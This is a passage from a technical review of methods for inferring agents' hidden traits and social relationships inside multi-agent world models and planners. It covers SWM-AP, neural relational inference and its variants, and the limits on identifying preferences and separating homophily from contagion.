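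In both studies, the trained planner did well without a component for inferring skill. In the 2021 version with four agents, it achieved a product of equality and productivity 12% higher than the tax formula of the economist Emmanuel Saez did. That formula uses the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax rates, but assumes that one agent's response doesn't affect another's.

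Zhang and colleagues compared SWM-AP with PPO and MBPO, using four agents on a 25-by-25 map. SWM-AP matched PPO's productivity and achieved significantly more equality, so it had the highest product of productivity and equality. MBPO's tax policy also favoured equality but greatly reduced productivity. SWM-AP's prediction error also fell faster early in training, and they believe this is why its planner did better.

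The tax task may not require the planner to know much about individuals. Every agent faces the same tax schedule, so the best schedule would not change if two agents swapped skills and all their other attributes. The planner mainly needs to know the mix of skills, and it can infer much of that as the episode goes on, because an agent that owns many coins and has built many houses is probably a good builder.

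### Agents that learn while the planner watches

The ELBO derivation assumes that each agent's policy is fixed once its trait and the mechanism are known. The agents in the tax task violate this assumption because they keep learning throughout training, even though their skills never change. The agents in the facility task follow fixed rules.

For example, a highly skilled agent early in training may not have discovered that building is profitable. It then gathers wood like an unskilled agent, so the tracker can't tell the two apart from their behaviour. Once skilled agents have learned to build, a dynamics model trained on the old trajectories would still predict that they gather wood.

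The planner makes this worse by changing the taxes while the agents adapt. Zheng and colleagues call the two-level problem "highly unstable". To stabilise it, they introduce labour costs gradually, then taxes, and expose the agents to random tax rates before the planner starts to optimise. Agents that have trained under many tax schedules respond more predictably to a new one.

SWM-AP's success in this task shows that the method can work in at least one small economy where the assumption fails. The derivation doesn't explain why, but the agents may change slowly enough for the world model to keep up with them as it retrains on new trajectories.

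### How much of the gain comes from traits?

A network with memory can often replace an explicit trait, so a fair test would give the baseline a memory. In the library and sports hall example, the planner needs to store only whether the resident came last time. SWM-AP's online tracker provides this kind of memory by condensing the history into an estimate that the policy can use.

In the facility and team tasks, the PPO and MBPO policies had the same design as SWM-AP's, with no recurrent layer to carry information between steps. They responded to the current state alone, while SWM-AP's policy also received a summary of the past. In the facility task, Dreamer was the baseline with a memory, and it came closest to SWM-AP in the 32-agent version. For the team task, Zhang and colleagues list the designs of only two baselines, PPO and MBPO, neither of which has a memory. The team task's results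 therefore can't separate the benefit of inferring types from the benefit of having any memory.

No baseline in the tax task had both a world model and a memory. PPO had a memory but no world model. Its recurrent network had the same design as SWM-AP's policy, so the difference in their results must come from the world model, the traits or both. MBPO had a world model but no recurrent layer in its policy, and its learning rate was five times higher than SWM-AP's. Any of these differences might explain its low productivity.

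Even a perfect comparison with these methods wouldn't show whether traits help inside the world model, because SWM-AP also gives the traits to the policy. A planner might do better because the world model simulates residents more realistically, or because the policy has more information about the real ones. To separate these effects, researchers would need versions of SWM-AP that give the traits to only the world model or only the policy.

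The lower prediction errors are direct evidence about the world model, but they don't guarantee better decisions, because decisions depend on how the model ranks the options. Suppose one site would attract 20 visits and another 21. A model that predicts 15 and 16 is off by five visits for each site but picks the busier one, while a model that predicts 20.8 and 20.2 is off by only 0.8 but picks the wrong one.

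*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2014 study of an educational game in which Mandel and colleagues found that a model's predictions for new learners improved while the reward from the teaching policy it selected fell. Conversely, a negotiator may get a good deal without predicting the other side correctly. Of the 106 evaluations that Jiang and Wang classified, 40 mainly measured whether a system succeeded at its task. Zhang and colleagues measured both prediction error and reward, which is better than measuring either alone, but they didn't test whether one caused the other.

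### When the tracker takes a shortcut

The dynamics model can sometimes predict well without knowing an agent's type. To check whether the hindsight tracker had learned the types in the team task, Zhang and colleagues used a confusion matrix to compare its output with the true types. The matrix has a row for each true type and a column for each inferred type, so all the cases lie on the diagonal if the tracker makes no mistakes.

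After ordinary training, most cases lay on the diagonal, but a noticeable number did not. The paper attributes these exceptions to "modeling shortcuts". Late in an episode, an agent's position and recent movements suggest what it will do next. An agent that has spent 20 steps going back and forth to the same corner will probably go there again, and the model can predict this without identifying the agent's type. Those steps therefore provide little training signal for the tracker.

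They then trained the tracker only on states from the start of episodes. Every agent begins at a fixed position and receives a random type, so its starting position gives almost no information about its type. The tracker now separated the types more clearly. The task and the loss were the same, but knowing the type made a difference in these training examples.

The loss penalizes the shortcut only slightly. Suppose that knowing an agent's type reduces the squared error by 0.1 in each of the first five steps of an episode and doesn't change it in the other 45. Averaged over all 50 steps, the reduction is only 0.01. Mistakes about a few agents would hardly affect the average error, so an engineer who looked only at that average could easily miss them.

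Those mistakes can become serious when the planner changes the rules. A model that has learned that an agent goes to a particular corner may fail when a new team gives the agent a reason to go elsewhere, while a model that represents what the agent can produce and store is more likely to predict the change. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the more accurate tracker led to better team assignments.

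### Learning about agents while steering them

A planner's choices affect what it can learn. If it only opens libraries, it learns little about who likes sport. Opening a sports hall might mean fewer visits this month but help it decide what to build for the next ten years. SWM-AP has no separate mechanism for such experiments, though its policy could learn to run them if they raised the reward later in the episode.

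Control theorists have studied this trade-off with simpler models of agents and stronger guarantees. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), each agent minimises a private cost that depends on its own action and the incentive the planner announces. The planner estimates the agents' types as it goes. Its regret is its total shortfall relative to an oracle. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round approaches zero. For instance, if the total shortfall were 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, the average would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

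The paper proves that its method has this property and that the estimated types converge to the true ones. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) also lets the planner learn agents' preferences while steering them, and it relaxes the usual requirements on how much incentives must vary for the planner to learn. SWM-AP has no such guarantees, but it can learn the dynamics of an economy in which agents trade and affect one another's incomes, without anyone specifying the agents' cost functions.

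### Separating the teammate from the environment

*Dreaming Of Others* puts other agents inside a world model in a different way, by splitting Dreamer's hidden state into one part for the environment and one for the teammate. One decoder reconstructs what the agent sees from the environment part, and another predicts the teammate's next action from the teammate part. The agent's policy and critic receive the teammate part along with the model's memory.

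The loss for the teammate part also has two terms. One rewards accurate predictions of the teammate's action, and the other is a KL divergence that penalises the teammate part for departing from the model's prediction from the previous step. This should keep a teammate's inferred traits from changing abruptly without evidence.

SWM-AP infers one fixed set of traits for a whole episode and learns them by predicting the state, whereas the proposed model would update its description of the teammate at every step and learn it by predicting actions. Predicting actions gives a more direct signal, because an action can reveal a preference even if it barely changes the state. But a description that changes at every step can mix lasting traits with passing goals, and the design has no mechanism to separate them.

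The model may also fail to separate the teammate fully from the environment. The first decoder has to reconstruct the whole observation from the environment part, and the observation often includes the teammate. The environment part must then contain the teammate's position, which may reveal a good deal about what the teammate is doing. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, so it is not known whether this matters.

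### Later systems with results

*On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (Lu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents NIVA, a traffic simulator that gives each driver a hidden driving style and one of six intentions, which might correspond to turning left or going straight on. This resembles the distinction between a lasting trait and a mental state. NIVA trains by maximising an ELBO on nearly 487,000 scenes recorded on real roads, from the self-driving car company Waymo.

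In a public benchmark, systems observe 1.1 seconds of traffic and simulate the next eight seconds. NIVA scored 0.754 for overall realism, just behind the best system's 0.760. It had the lowest error when scored only on the closest of its 32 simulated futures. In one example, changing a car's style but not its history or intention produced a longer, more aggressive path.

Lu and colleagues did not test NIVA without the style variable, so these scores don't show that styles improve prediction. When NIVA generates a scene, it draws each driver's style at random and holds it fixed for the whole simulation, instead of identifying the style of a particular driver. This is a sensible way to create varied drivers for testing a self-driving car, but the car couldn't use it to work out whether the driver in the next lane is impatient.

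*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that learning to predict helps an agent work with different partners. Its system, CECP, learns to cook with different partners in different kitchens in the game Overcooked. A recurrent network condenses the episode's history into a vector, which the policy uses to choose an action. During training, another part of the network has to predict the next state from the same vector and the agent's own action. It can't do this well without anticipating the partner's action, so the vector has to include information about the partner.

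CECP therefore contains a one-step world model but doesn't use it for imagined rollouts. The policy learns from three billion steps in the game itself. Its training partners were copies of six agents, saved early, midway and late in their own training so that they differed in skill.

Without the prediction task, CECP did clearly worse with partners it had not trained with. The SWM-AP experiments lack a comparison like this, which changes only one component. The comparison shows that the prediction task improved CECP's decisions. It does not show that a separate trait variable would also improve them, because CECP has none.

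The vector still contained information about skill. A simple classifier could use it to estimate whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and became more accurate as the episode went on. The same test failed on CEC, an earlier system that trains only with copies of itself. CEC lacked both the prediction task and the varied partners, so either could explain the difference.

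CECP also adapted its actions to its partner's skill. In one situation, it had an onion that it could put into either of two pots. With a skilled partner, it usually chose the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add another onion. With a less skilled partner, it preferred the pot that needed only one more onion, which guaranteed that at least one soup would start cooking.

The researchers then recruited 73 people, who played with CECP and five other systems in two kitchens that were not part of CECP's training. CECP had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable. Its estimates of participants' skill only loosely matched their self-reported experience. Zhang, Liang and colleagues conclude that the vector captures a partner's broad level of skill but not that partner's detailed intentions.

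*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP, a system for working with partners who are sometimes out of sight. PIP infers a partner's hidden location and behavioural tendencies from the agent's own history. It uses these estimates to choose actions directly, without simulating what the partner would do next. PIP had the highest average score in three test environments and was also tested with people in one of them.

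## How can a model represent relationships between agents?

Most methods represent relationships as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each relationship is an edge with a type or a strength. Neural networks can infer these edges from recorded movement without labels. In simulations of a few particles connected by springs, they get nearly all the edges right, but they do worse with more agents or when the edges change often. With real people, researchers can usually check only whether the edges improve predictions, because nobody has recorded the true relationships.

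### Why traits are not enough

One score per person can't predict how people treat each other, because they act differently towards a friend, a rival and a boss. Suppose Anna, a resident of the planner's town, joins Ben whenever he is in the park and leaves when Carl arrives, while Dora joins Carl and avoids Ben. A single popularity score for Ben would have to be high to explain Anna's behaviour and low to explain Dora's. The model needs either a rule about which kinds of resident get on, or a separate variable for each pair.

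If a model uses a separate variable for each relationship, the number of variables grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Anna may admire Ben while Ben barely notices her, so each pair has two directed relationships, and a town of N residents has N sets of traits but N(N − 1) relationships. Eight residents have 56 relationships and 32 have 992. Even if each relationship is either present or absent, eight residents could form 2⁵⁶ networks, or about 72 quadrillion, whereas one yes-or-no trait per resident allows only 256 combinations.

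A model also has less evidence about each relationship than about each agent's traits. Anything Anna does could be evidence about her traits, but only her actions in situations that involve Ben are evidence about their friendship.

### How neural relational inference works

The simplest way to look for relationships is to check whose movements are correlated. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026) notes that such statistical measures ignore how the system works and fail when its dynamics are complex. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced NRI, a method that learns the relationships and the dynamics together. Most later methods build on it.

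NRI consists of an encoder, which infers the edges, and a decoder, which uses them to predict movement. Take five particles, some of them connected by invisible springs:

1. The encoder turns each particle's whole trajectory into a vector.
2. For each of the 20 ordered pairs, it combines the two particles' vectors into an edge vector.
3. Each particle adds up the edge vectors that point to it, and a small network turns the sum into a new vector for that particle.
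4. The encoder combines the new vectors in pairs and outputs a probability for each edge type, such as 0.97 for type A and 0.03 for type B.
5. NRI draws an edge type for each pair from these probabilities. During training it uses a smoothed version of this choice, so that prediction errors can still guide changes to the encoder.
6. The decoder has a separate small network for each edge type. For each pair, the network for the chosen type computes a message from the two particles' current states. Each particle adds up its messages, and another network turns the sum into a change in position and velocity.

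The encoder combines the vectors twice because two particles attached to the same third particle may move together even if no spring connects them. The first edge vector depends only on the pair's own trajectories, while the second can take the third particle into account.

Training NRI maximises an ELBO, as in VariBAD, with a prior over edge types. The types have no labels during training, so type A might turn out to represent a spring or the absence of one. Engineers can also reserve one type for "no edge", and no messages pass along edges of that type.

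A decoder trained to predict only one step could learn to ignore the edges, because a particle's velocity hardly changes in that time. But the displacement caused by a constant pull grows with the square of time, so ignoring a spring causes an error 100 times as large after ten steps as after one, and a squared error 10,000 times as large. Kipf and colleagues therefore train the decoder to predict ten steps in a row.

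### Springs, charges and basketball players

Kipf and colleagues tested NRI on three simulated systems, each with 50,000 training examples. Pairs of particles were either connected by a spring or not, charged particles either attracted or repelled each other, and oscillators either influenced each other's rhythm or did not. The table shows the percentage of edges that NRI identified correctly. Guessing would get 50%, and correlation-based methods got between 50% and 63%. The last column shows results for an encoder trained on the true edges.

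| System | NRI, 5 objects | NRI, 10 objects | Trained on true edges, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charged particles | 82.1 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Oscillators | 96.0 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

With ten charged particles, the trajectories contain enough information to identify about 95% of the edges, but NRI identifies only 71%. It is trained only to reduce prediction error, and Kipf and colleagues point out that distant particles affect each other so weakly that a wrong edge between them hardly changes the prediction.

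Distinguishing edge types improved NRI's predictions much more for particles connected by springs than for charged particles. When predicting 20 steps ahead, NRI's squared error for five particles with springs was about 300 times smaller than that of a version that sent messages between all pairs without distinguishing edge types. For charged particles, it was 24% smaller.

The researchers also used two sets of real recordings. The first tracked 31 points on the body of one person walking. NRI made better long-term predictions than the version without edge types, but many of its edges connected one hand to the other hand or to the feet. A graph that followed the skeleton predicted movement poorly. An edge in NRI therefore means that one object's movement helps to predict another's, whether or not the two are physically connected.

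The second set contained 12,000 four-second clips of professional basketball. Each showed a pick and roll, in which one attacker blocks a defender to free the teammate who has the ball. NRI predicted the movements of the ball and four players better than a recurrent network, but only as well as the version without edge types. One edge type mostly linked the ball and the player handling it to everyone else. This pattern is sensible, but nobody can calculate how many edges were right because there is no record of the true relationships.

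### Edges that change over time

NRI gives each pair of agents one edge type for the whole recording, which suits particles joined by springs better than basketball players, whose interactions change during play. *Dynamic Neural Relational Inference for Forecasting Trajectories* (Graber and Schwing, 2020) presented dNRI, which infers a new graph at every time step. During training, its encoder uses both past and future time steps from the recording. A second network learns to predict the same edges from the past alone, much as SWM-AP's online tracker learns from its hindsight tracker.

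In one simulation, two particles pushed a third away whenever they came close to it. dNRI recovered the edges better than NRI, with an F1 score of 54 out of 100 against 27, but it still made many mistakes. F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that the model finds. On real data, dNRI predicted basketball players' movements better than NRI. It also outperformed a model without edge types on recordings of cars, cyclists and pedestrians at German junctions.

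In *Dynamic Relational Inference in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Xiao, Singh and Yu (2020) tested how the speed at which relationships change affects how well a model recovers them. They added and removed springs between simulated particles at regular intervals and compared NRI with their own system, DYARI.

| Steps between changes | Edges correct, NRI | Edges correct, DYARI | DYARI's squared prediction error (millionths) |
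|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | 99% | 26 |
| 20 | 52% | 92% | 41 |
| 8 | 51% | 91% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 74% | 3.6 |

DYARI made its best predictions in the condition where it identified the fewest edges. A spring that lasts only four steps may change a particle's path so little that missing the spring barely increases the prediction error. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right relationships.

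DYARI also works best when it updates its edges as often as the springs change. When the springs changed every 40 steps but DYARI updated every four, its accuracy fell from 99% to 80%. When the springs changed every eight steps but DYARI updated every 40, it did no better than guessing. With real people, nobody knows the right interval in advance. In recordings of ten basketball players, shorter intervals gave lower prediction errors, but the spring results show that this doesn't guarantee more accurate edges.

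dNRI and DYARI track interactions that change much faster than a friendship or a rivalry. For example, a defender may guard one attacker and then switch to another, though both attackers are the defender's opponents throughout the game. These interactions differ from lasting relationships much as mental states differ from latent traits. To represent Anna's friendship with Ben, a model would need a lasting variable for the pair, which dNRI and DYARI lack, as well as a temporary one for whether the friendship affects what Anna is doing now.

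### One rule for each pair of types

Another approach is to divide agents into types and learn one rule for each ordered pair of types. Lu, Maggioni and Tang (2019), in *Learning interaction kernels in heterogeneous systems of agents from multiple trajectories*, assume that each agent moves according to

velocity of i = Σ φ(distance from i to j) × (xⱼ − xᵢ) / (number of agents of j's type)

The sum runs over all other agents j, and x is an agent's position. The function φ, called an interaction kernel, depends on the types of both i and j. Suppose Ben is two metres from Anna and is the only agent of his type. If φ is 0.5 at that distance, Anna moves towards Ben at one metre per second, and if φ is −0.5, she moves away at the same speed. The order of the types matters, so predators can approach prey while prey flee.

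With two types, a model needs only four kernels, whether the town has eight residents or 32. If Anna and Ben belong to one type and Carl and Dora to the other, their behaviour in the park follows from a single pattern, in which residents approach their own type and avoid the other.

This structure also makes learning much easier. The positions of eight residents on a map are 16 numbers, and Lu, Maggioni and Tang warn that general methods for learning a function of that many variables need impractical amounts of data. Each kernel depends on only one number, the distance. They prove that their estimates approach the true kernels as the number of recordings grows, at the best rate possible for a function of one variable. The proof assumes, roughly, that different kernels produce noticeably different movement. They tested the method on simulated opinions, predators and particles.

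However, someone has to specify every agent's type beforehand. *Learning Collective Behaviors from Observation* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) reviews extensions in which kernels also depend on velocities or on an inner state, such as an opinion or an emotion, but these still require the types to be known. The review's example closest to real data uses planetary motion from a highly accurate synthetic database built by NASA.

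The model also applies the same kernel to every pair of agents with the same two types. If Anna has two colleagues of the same type and is friends with only one of them, the model can't represent the difference. Adding types helps, but if each of 32 residents had a separate type, the model would again need a kernel for each of the 992 ordered pairs.

### Relationships of several kinds and strengths

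Two people can be neighbours, colleagues and rivals at once. If a model allows only one edge type per pair, it needs a type for every combination of relationships. Three yes-or-no relationships need 2³ = 8 types, and ten need 1,024. *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (Webb, Day and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a separate graph for each kind of interaction, so ten kinds need only ten graphs.

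Relationships also vary in strength. *GraIP* (2026), which tests methods for inferring graphs from data, describes a version of NRI that replaces yes-or-no edges with continuous weights. A more radical change comes from Yang, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Inspired Neural Networks for Relational Inference*. Their system, BINN, gives each agent a positive, neutral or negative preference for each of several hidden categories. Agents then influence one another's preferences. With one category and most of the settings at their simplest, an agent's preference z changes at the rate

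−z + tanh(w × z′)

where z′ is another agent's preference, w is that agent's influence, and tanh keeps the effect between −1 and 1. If Anna is neutral about the library (z = 0) and Ben strongly favours it (z′ = 1), an influence of 0.5 moves Anna's preference up at a rate of 0.46. An influence of −0.5, which might describe a rival, moves it down at the same rate.

In practice, BINN calculates influence from the distance between agents. A second version, BINN+, assumes that people influence each other more when they are closer, and multiplies this effect by a learned number for each pair. The table shows squared prediction errors, in thousandths.

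| Data | BINN+ | BINN | dNRI | NRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrians, in groups of five | 12.0 | 21.6 | 40.0 | 84.9 |
| Real basketball players, in groups of ten | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | not reported |

BINN+ has a large lead on the simulated pedestrians, but Yang, Leonard and colleagues describe its result on the real players as comparable to dNRI's. The four categories it learned for pedestrians corresponded to walking left, right, up and down. These are easy to interpret, but they describe where people are going rather than how they relate to each other.

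### Missing agents and real traffic

Most of these methods also need to observe every agent at every time step. *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (2026), which applies relational inference to blood flow in the heart, cites a finding that current NRI designs assume every object is always present. dNRI is at least a partial exception, since road users entered and left its traffic recordings.

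Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, deal with agents that are missing from a recording altogether. Inferring a hidden agent's relationships requires its trajectory, but knowing those relationships would help reconstruct it. Their system, SIHA, first guesses the trajectory from the visible agents and uses NRI to infer edges from the guess. It then uses the edges to improve the guess, and repeats.

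In the three simulated systems from the original NRI tests, with one to five agents hidden, SIHA identified the edges between visible agents more accurately than NRI. Its predictions of the visible agents' movements were not always better. The tests of SIHA also included real recordings of human movement with whole limbs removed. SIHA needs complete recordings for training, so it could fill in a resident who is out of sight today but not one who has never been recorded.

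The most informative recent test with real people is *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025). It used one prediction model on four driving datasets and changed only how the model represented who influences whom. In one version, the network learned these links, or edges, from prediction errors alone. In others, it first learned to predict edges that the researchers had defined, such as an edge from whoever passes a crossing point first to whoever passes second.

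Freely learned edges made predictions worse more often than not, while well-defined edges often clearly improved them. This fits the results with charged particles, where prediction error was also a poor indicator of whether the edges were correct.

A rule that looks for crossing paths finds no interaction when a pedestrian waits at the kerb for a car, even though the pedestrian is standing still because of the car. Mészáros and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that speeds up slow road users along their own routes and checks whether the paths would have crossed. Even with this rule, these edges only describe who gives way to whom for a few seconds, usually between strangers.

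### When the relationships are part of the rules

A simulator can also represent the relationships explicitly. AdaSociety (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the environment in which SWM-AP's planner assigned agents to teams, stores these relationships in a graph called the social state, which every agent can see. Its first layer contains the agents, and higher layers contain groups and groups of groups. Connections have a direction, so if agent i connects to agent j but j does not connect back, i shares its reward or information with j and gets nothing in return. Depending on the game, the connections are fixed, change on a schedule, or change when agents choose to make or break them.

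In these games, a relationship between agents can change the best action even when everyone's skills stay the same. Carpenters can make hammers but can hold only one each. Miners can't make hammers but can hold many, and hammers are worth more when miners hold them. A carpenter who drops a hammer for a miner benefits only if the two share rewards.

An agent that knows the graph may still be unable to use it well. In the game Contract, agents first choose groups, whose members later split their rewards equally. In Negotiation, they bargain over the shares. The table shows average rewards as a percentage of the best achievable. PPO is the standard learning algorithm that SWM-AP also uses. The curriculum trains agents on shared rewards first, then on varied social structures, and only then lets them choose their own connections. The last column shows results for GPT-4, a language model from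 2023, combined with hand-written rules for movement.

| Game | PPO | Curriculum | GPT-4 with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, easy | 23 | 91 | 84 |
| Contract, hard | 12 | 28 | 65 |
| Negotiation, easy | 23 | 35 | 87 |
| Negotiation, hard | 11 | 19 | 69 |

The PPO agents had the same graph as the others but mostly failed to cooperate. GPT-4 had an advantage because Huang and colleagues told it the rules and how carpenters and miners differ.

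An edge in AdaSociety determines who receives a reward or a piece of information, whether or not it shows in anyone's movement. NRI, by contrast, infers an edge only because it helps to predict movement, so it may connect two residents who share a taste for books but don't influence each other. A researcher could hide AdaSociety's graph from a model and test whether the model can recover it from behaviour. Because the true graph is known, this would measure how well the model recovers social relationships, as the spring simulations do for physical ones.

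### Ties that leave little trace in movement

Methods first developed on springs and charges work best when influence depends on agents' current positions, but in many human relationships it doesn't. If Anna's manager asks her to work on Saturday, she stays out of the park even though the manager is nowhere near it. NRI can represent one-way influence, but it has to infer that influence from both people's movements, and the manager's movements may show no sign of the request.

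Obligations depend on past events. If Ben helped Anna move house last year, she may help him this week in return and then owe him nothing. If a model's recordings begin this month, they omit Ben's help, and the model may wrongly predict that Anna will do him another favour.

Reputation involves third parties. Dora may avoid Ben because of something Carl told her, even if she has never met him. NRI's decoder computes each message from two agents' states and then sums the messages, so it has no natural way to represent that Carl changed how Dora responds to Ben, unless the edge between Dora and Ben already reflects the change.

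Some related agents never meet. Rivals who avoid each other, or a brother and sister who live at opposite ends of town, can look like strangers. If an edge makes no difference to any prediction, only the prior affects its estimated probability during training. In one experiment on walking, Kipf and colleagues set the prior probability of "no edge" at 0.91. With that setting, a well-trained NRI model would give the brother and sister a 91% chance of having no relationship, based entirely on that prior.

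## Are the inferred traits the agents' real traits?

It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether the inferred traits are real. An embedding that improves prediction contains information about the agent that is useful in situations like the recorded ones, but the individual numbers in it may not measure traits such as the agent's taste for books or skill at building. To be measured this way, a trait must be identifiable, meaning that the data could in principle single out one value for it. Several kinds of trait are not identifiable, however long the recording is.

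### Different traits, identical predictions

Suppose one network labels the library-goers at the fork type 1 and the park-goers type 2, and another network does the reverse. The predictions are the same as long as each predictor uses its own network's numbering. Four types can be numbered in 24 ways. This ambiguity is harmless when someone knows the true types of a few agents, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues did when they checked SWM-AP's output against their own simulation.

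Continuous embeddings have a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose Anna's traits are 1 for books and 0 for sport, and a predictor scores each building by multiplying her traits by the building's weights and adding the results. The library has weights (1, 0) and scores 1, while the sports hall has weights (0, 1) and scores 0. If we rotate all three vectors by 45 degrees, Anna becomes (0.71, 0.71), the library (0.71, 0.71) and the hall (−0.71, 0.71). The scores are still 1 and 0, and a Gaussian prior with the same spread in every direction gives both versions of Anna the same probability. But the first number no longer measures only her taste for books, and a planner who edited it would change her taste for sport as well.

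Different combinations of preferences and beliefs can also produce the same behavior. Anna values a library visit at 10 but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the library is open, so the trip is worth 2 to her on average. Ben knows that it is open but values a visit at only 2. Both value the park at 3, so both take the right-hand road every morning. If the planner puts up a sign with the opening hours, only Anna will switch to the library.

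*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that a longer recording can't help in a case like this. Suppose two worlds produce the same recordings but call for different actions, such as putting up the sign or saving the money. A method that relies on the recordings alone must behave the same way in both worlds. If it recommends the sign with probability 0.7 in the world where the sign would work, it does the same in the world where the sign is useless, and is wrong there 70% of the time. No such method can get its error below 50% in both worlds. A single statement from Anna about what she believes could show which world is the real one.

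### Unusual wants or bad decisions?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a decision procedure p, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer p and R from it, but many pairs produce the same policy. Each row below gives a pair that would explain why a resident walks to the library every morning.

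| What the resident wants | How the resident decides |
|---|---|
| To visit the library | Picks the best option |
| To avoid the library | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Turns left regardless |
| To perform whatever action they in fact perform | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function fits every policy if the decision procedure can be anything. Their proof uses a procedure that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would not help.

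Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not select the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and the pairs in the last two rows of the table need hardly any more, so they are close to the shortest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic pair needs a longer program, because it has to record the size of each bias, such as how much the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods in one experiment. Program length also depends on the programming language.

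The possibility that a resident hates the library and always picks the option they like least is harder to rule out. In any ordinary programming language, reversing both the wants and the decision procedure takes only a few extra instructions, so this explanation is barely more complex than the one in which the resident loves the library and chooses sensibly. The two explanations also predict the same behavior in every new situation. But a planner who cared about the resident's welfare would build a second library if the resident loved the first, and close the first if the resident hated it.

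Nobody takes the self-defeating resident seriously as an explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is informative. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". A mild one can be enough to separate two explanations. If we assume that everyone values money, the planner can tell the two residents apart by paying a bonus for library visits. The book lover will keep coming, but the self-defeating resident will stay away if the bonus is large enough that the library is no longer the worst option.

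The argument therefore rules out inferring preferences without assumptions, and later researchers have mostly asked which assumptions to make. Inverse planning assumes that people are approximately rational. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to improve on this: adding specific biases to the model by hand, or learning the decision procedure from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) uses the second method. In Armstrong and Mindermann's description, a network starts as a noisily rational decision-maker and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. This starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it steers the network away from the self-defeating explanation.

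Biases can even help an observer infer what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the observer can't infer their preference from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward, but the observer can infer the preference only if they know the person is an optimist.

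*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which reward functions stay indistinguishable under several common models of behaviour. It concludes that nobody can realistically remove all of this ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Friends who influence each other, or friends who are alike

Relationships add another ambiguity, because friends who are merely alike can seem to influence each other strongly. Suppose half the residents are book lovers, who visit the library on a given day with probability 0.9, and the rest visit with probability 0.2. Residents make friends only with their own type, and nobody influences anybody. If Ben visited yesterday, he is probably a book lover, so his friend Anna probably is too, and she visits today with probability 0.77. If Ben did not visit, the probability is 0.28.

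*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that this problem is general. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is influence along those ties. If an unobserved trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, observational data can't separate homophily from contagion without strong further assumptions. Knowing who acted first doesn't help, because Ben's earlier visit is still evidence about Anna's type.

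Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular workaround. If Anna names Ben as a friend but Ben doesn't name Anna, influence should run mainly from Ben to Anna, so a stronger statistical link in that direction looks like evidence of influence. They simulated 400 people who had no influence on each other, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. The link was stronger in the expected direction in about 77% of the simulations.

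It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of copying to a personal trait. In another simulation, each person had a fixed trait, and friends tended to share it. Everyone first chose between two options at random, with equal odds. After that, one person at a time copied a random friend's choice, with rare exceptions. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, yet after 3,000 updates it clearly predicted who had chosen what. An encoder trained on such data could learn a "taste" that only reflects who copies whom.

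Shared surroundings cause a similar confusion, as *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains. Two friends on the same street may both stop visiting the library because of roadworks. Researchers could in theory measure every relevant trait and circumstance, but this is very expensive, and existing network data rarely include enough of them.

*Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) offers a partial solution. When similar people form ties, the network contains dense clusters, and a person's cluster is a clue to the hidden trait. Comparing people within the same cluster removes much of the false influence. The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true influence as the network grows. The proof assumes that ties stay fixed, that the network follows one of two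 standard models, and that other lasting traits which affect behaviour are unrelated to a person's position in the network. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extends the method to several networks at once, accounts for uncertainty about people's positions, and applies the method to teachers who ask one another for advice.

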